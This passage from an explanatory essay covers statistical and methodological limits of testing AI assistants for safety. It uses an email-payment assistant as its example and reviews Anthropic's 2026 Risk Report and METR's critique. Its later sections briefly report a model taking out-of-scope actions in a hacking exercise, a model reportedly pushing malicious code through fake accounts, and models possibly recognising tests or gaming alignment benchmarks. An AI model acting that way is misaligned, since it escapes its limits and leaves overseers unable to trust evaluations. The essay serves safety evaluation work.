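2. Set those circumstances deliberately, and test each important combination separately.
3. Hold out at least one setting that nobody uses to choose training data.
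4. Compare filters using training sets of equal size.

For the email assistant, the list would include whether a reader is present, who sent the message, how many steps the task has taken and whether the bank details are new. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so the company should start with those that are common in deployment or could cause serious harm. It can use a few labelled examples from deployment to find combinations it has missed.

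The third step guards against choosing a filter by luck. Suppose ten filters all produce assistants that fail 5% of the time, and the company tests each assistant 100 times. The best of the ten will typically fail only about twice. If the company picks that filter and reports a 2% failure rate, the figure will be too low because of luck, and a fresh test would probably give about 5%. A held-out setting also shows whether the training data have merely taught the assistant to pass familiar tests, as happened with Anthropic's honeypot scenarios. The company could choose a filter using invoices and client lists, then test it on file sharing. If it revises the data after seeing the result, it needs another held-out setting.

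Equal size means the same number of examples and, as far as possible, the same number of tokens and training steps. One of the training sets should be a random selection, because without it the company can't tell whether the benefit comes from the curation or may come from using less data or from almost any set of refusals. The company should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because retraining on the same data can produce a somewhat different model.

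To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two filters at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 480 runs per filter if the true rates are 22% and 15%, but about 2,300 per filter if they are 2% and 1%.

### How many clean runs are enough

If an assistant fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1% and n = 300, this is just under 5%. So if the assistant passes 300 runs without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 as the exact minimum for 1%. The same formula gives the others:

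| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The limit applies only to the kind of situation the company sampled. Suppose it draws 300 runs from the old test mix, which was 90% chat, and a fifth of the tool tasks have no reader. The sample then contains 30 tool tasks, six of them unread. Even if all 300 runs are clean, the company can rule out only a failure rate above about 10% on tool tasks and above 39% on unread ones, which make up 63% of the work in deployment.

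The runs also have to be independent. If the company runs each of 30 scenarios ten times, and each scenario either always passes or always fails, it has only 30 independent results and a limit of about 10%. Testing many situations also requires more runs of each, because some of the limits will be wrong by chance. To be 95% confident that the 1% limit holds in every one of 20 situations, the company needs about 600 clean runs of each.

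A 1% limit is weak protection for payments, since an assistant that handles a thousand invoices a week could still mishandle ten of them. Ruling out rarer failures this way soon takes too many prompts. Kaur asks how much a clean result should shift the odds between a model with a given harm rate and one with half that rate. At a harm rate of 1%, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold towards the safer model. At 0.1%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of the more harmful model by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve those odds if the harm rate is below about 0.0014%.

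A better test can provide more evidence than a larger one. Kaur imagines a procedure that provokes harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One clean result from it gives about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. A procedure that succeeded against 90% of both kinds would not help distinguish them. For the email assistant, a skilled tester's attempt to talk it into paying a fraudulent invoice may provide more evidence than thousands of routine invoices, if a well-aligned assistant would usually resist. But testers can't know these rates in advance, and must estimate them on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

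The measured failure rate can also be wrong if the raters differ from the people whose judgment matters or skip certain items, a problem Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) study in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. Suppose a fifth of the assistant's runs involve sensitive material and 10% of those go wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. The true failure rate is 2.8%, but if reviewers decline to rate half of the sensitive runs, the failure rate among rated runs is 2.0%. Guerdan and colleagues correct for this with another doubly robust estimate, which predicts the missing ratings partly with a language model that imitates particular kinds of rater. The method still assumes that the same kind of rater would rate the same kind of output the same way in both settings.

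### When tests and deployment differ

All of these calculations assume that each kind of situation has a stable failure rate, but open-ended use has no fixed distribution to sample from. Users find new tasks for an assistant once they trust it, and fraudsters keep changing their emails until one works. The company can keep sampling tasks after release, but an old result covers only the situations it was drawn from.

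The testers can also be wrong about the test itself. In all four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic examined in the assessment mentioned earlier, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Neither the models nor the testers knew about this unrecorded connection. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that also had internet access and included one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

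An alarming rate in one test may not apply to other tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute. That suggests a rate of roughly 11% to 35% for this exercise, in which the testers had switched on internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. The exercise did not measure how often the model would take out-of-scope actions while managing a mailbox.

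Better results on later models can be just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. The models could have been trained better, or they could have recognised the test. In terms of the diagram, recognising a test is another circumstance that affects behaviour and differs in deployment. Repeating the same test can't separate the two explanations. Testers could vary how artificial the scenario looks, or replay real tasks, and see whether the rate changes.

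### From small models to large ones

Many of the experiments on data selection used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines when cheap experiments like these can stand in for expensive ones. A controlled comparison can establish a causal effect in small models. Applying that result to a larger model requires the further assumption that the effect also holds there, which no number of experiments on small models can verify.

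Predictions from smaller models have a mixed record. The developers of one model with 67 billion parameters accurately predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions work best for pretraining loss, which changes smoothly with scale, and often fail when the training recipe changes. König and colleagues cite work showing that small models stop being reliable guides to data selection once other training settings change. Some behaviours appear only above a certain size, so smaller models can't show them. For example, a model too weak to carry out a fraud will look safe however its developer filtered the data.

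Comparing finished models is a poor substitute because they differ in much more than their data. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so the email company could use small models to discard filters that clearly fail, then fine-tune the model it intends to deploy separately on the two best sets and a random set of the same size. If the filters rank differently on the larger model, the company should rely on the larger model's results.

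### How one developer's evidence fared

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a developer combines such evidence into an overall judgment. One section argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and severe misalignment in all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It considers misalignment confined to certain contexts separately and concludes that the expected harm from it is also low. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had previously rated the risk "very low".

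The section lists many of the same limitations as this one. Models might detect tests more often than Anthropic believes, their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and misalignment in particular contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring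 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. There is also no agreed standard for such reviews. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

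A model may do no catastrophic harm because its training preserved the intended behaviour, or because it isn't capable of such harm. Jurkovic and colleagues' reasoning separates these two explanations, which a developer could easily confuse. Only the first is evidence that the developer chose the right data. The second can quickly stop being true. A month after the review, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were not only improving rapidly but also getting harder to measure.

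The email company could make a similar argument without relying on its assistant's training. If the payment software rejects every transfer to an unverified account, an assistant that tries to pay a fraudster will fail. The company would then need to test the software and look for ways around it. But if the company later removed the restriction, the assistant's clean payment record would not show that it had learned to check before paying.
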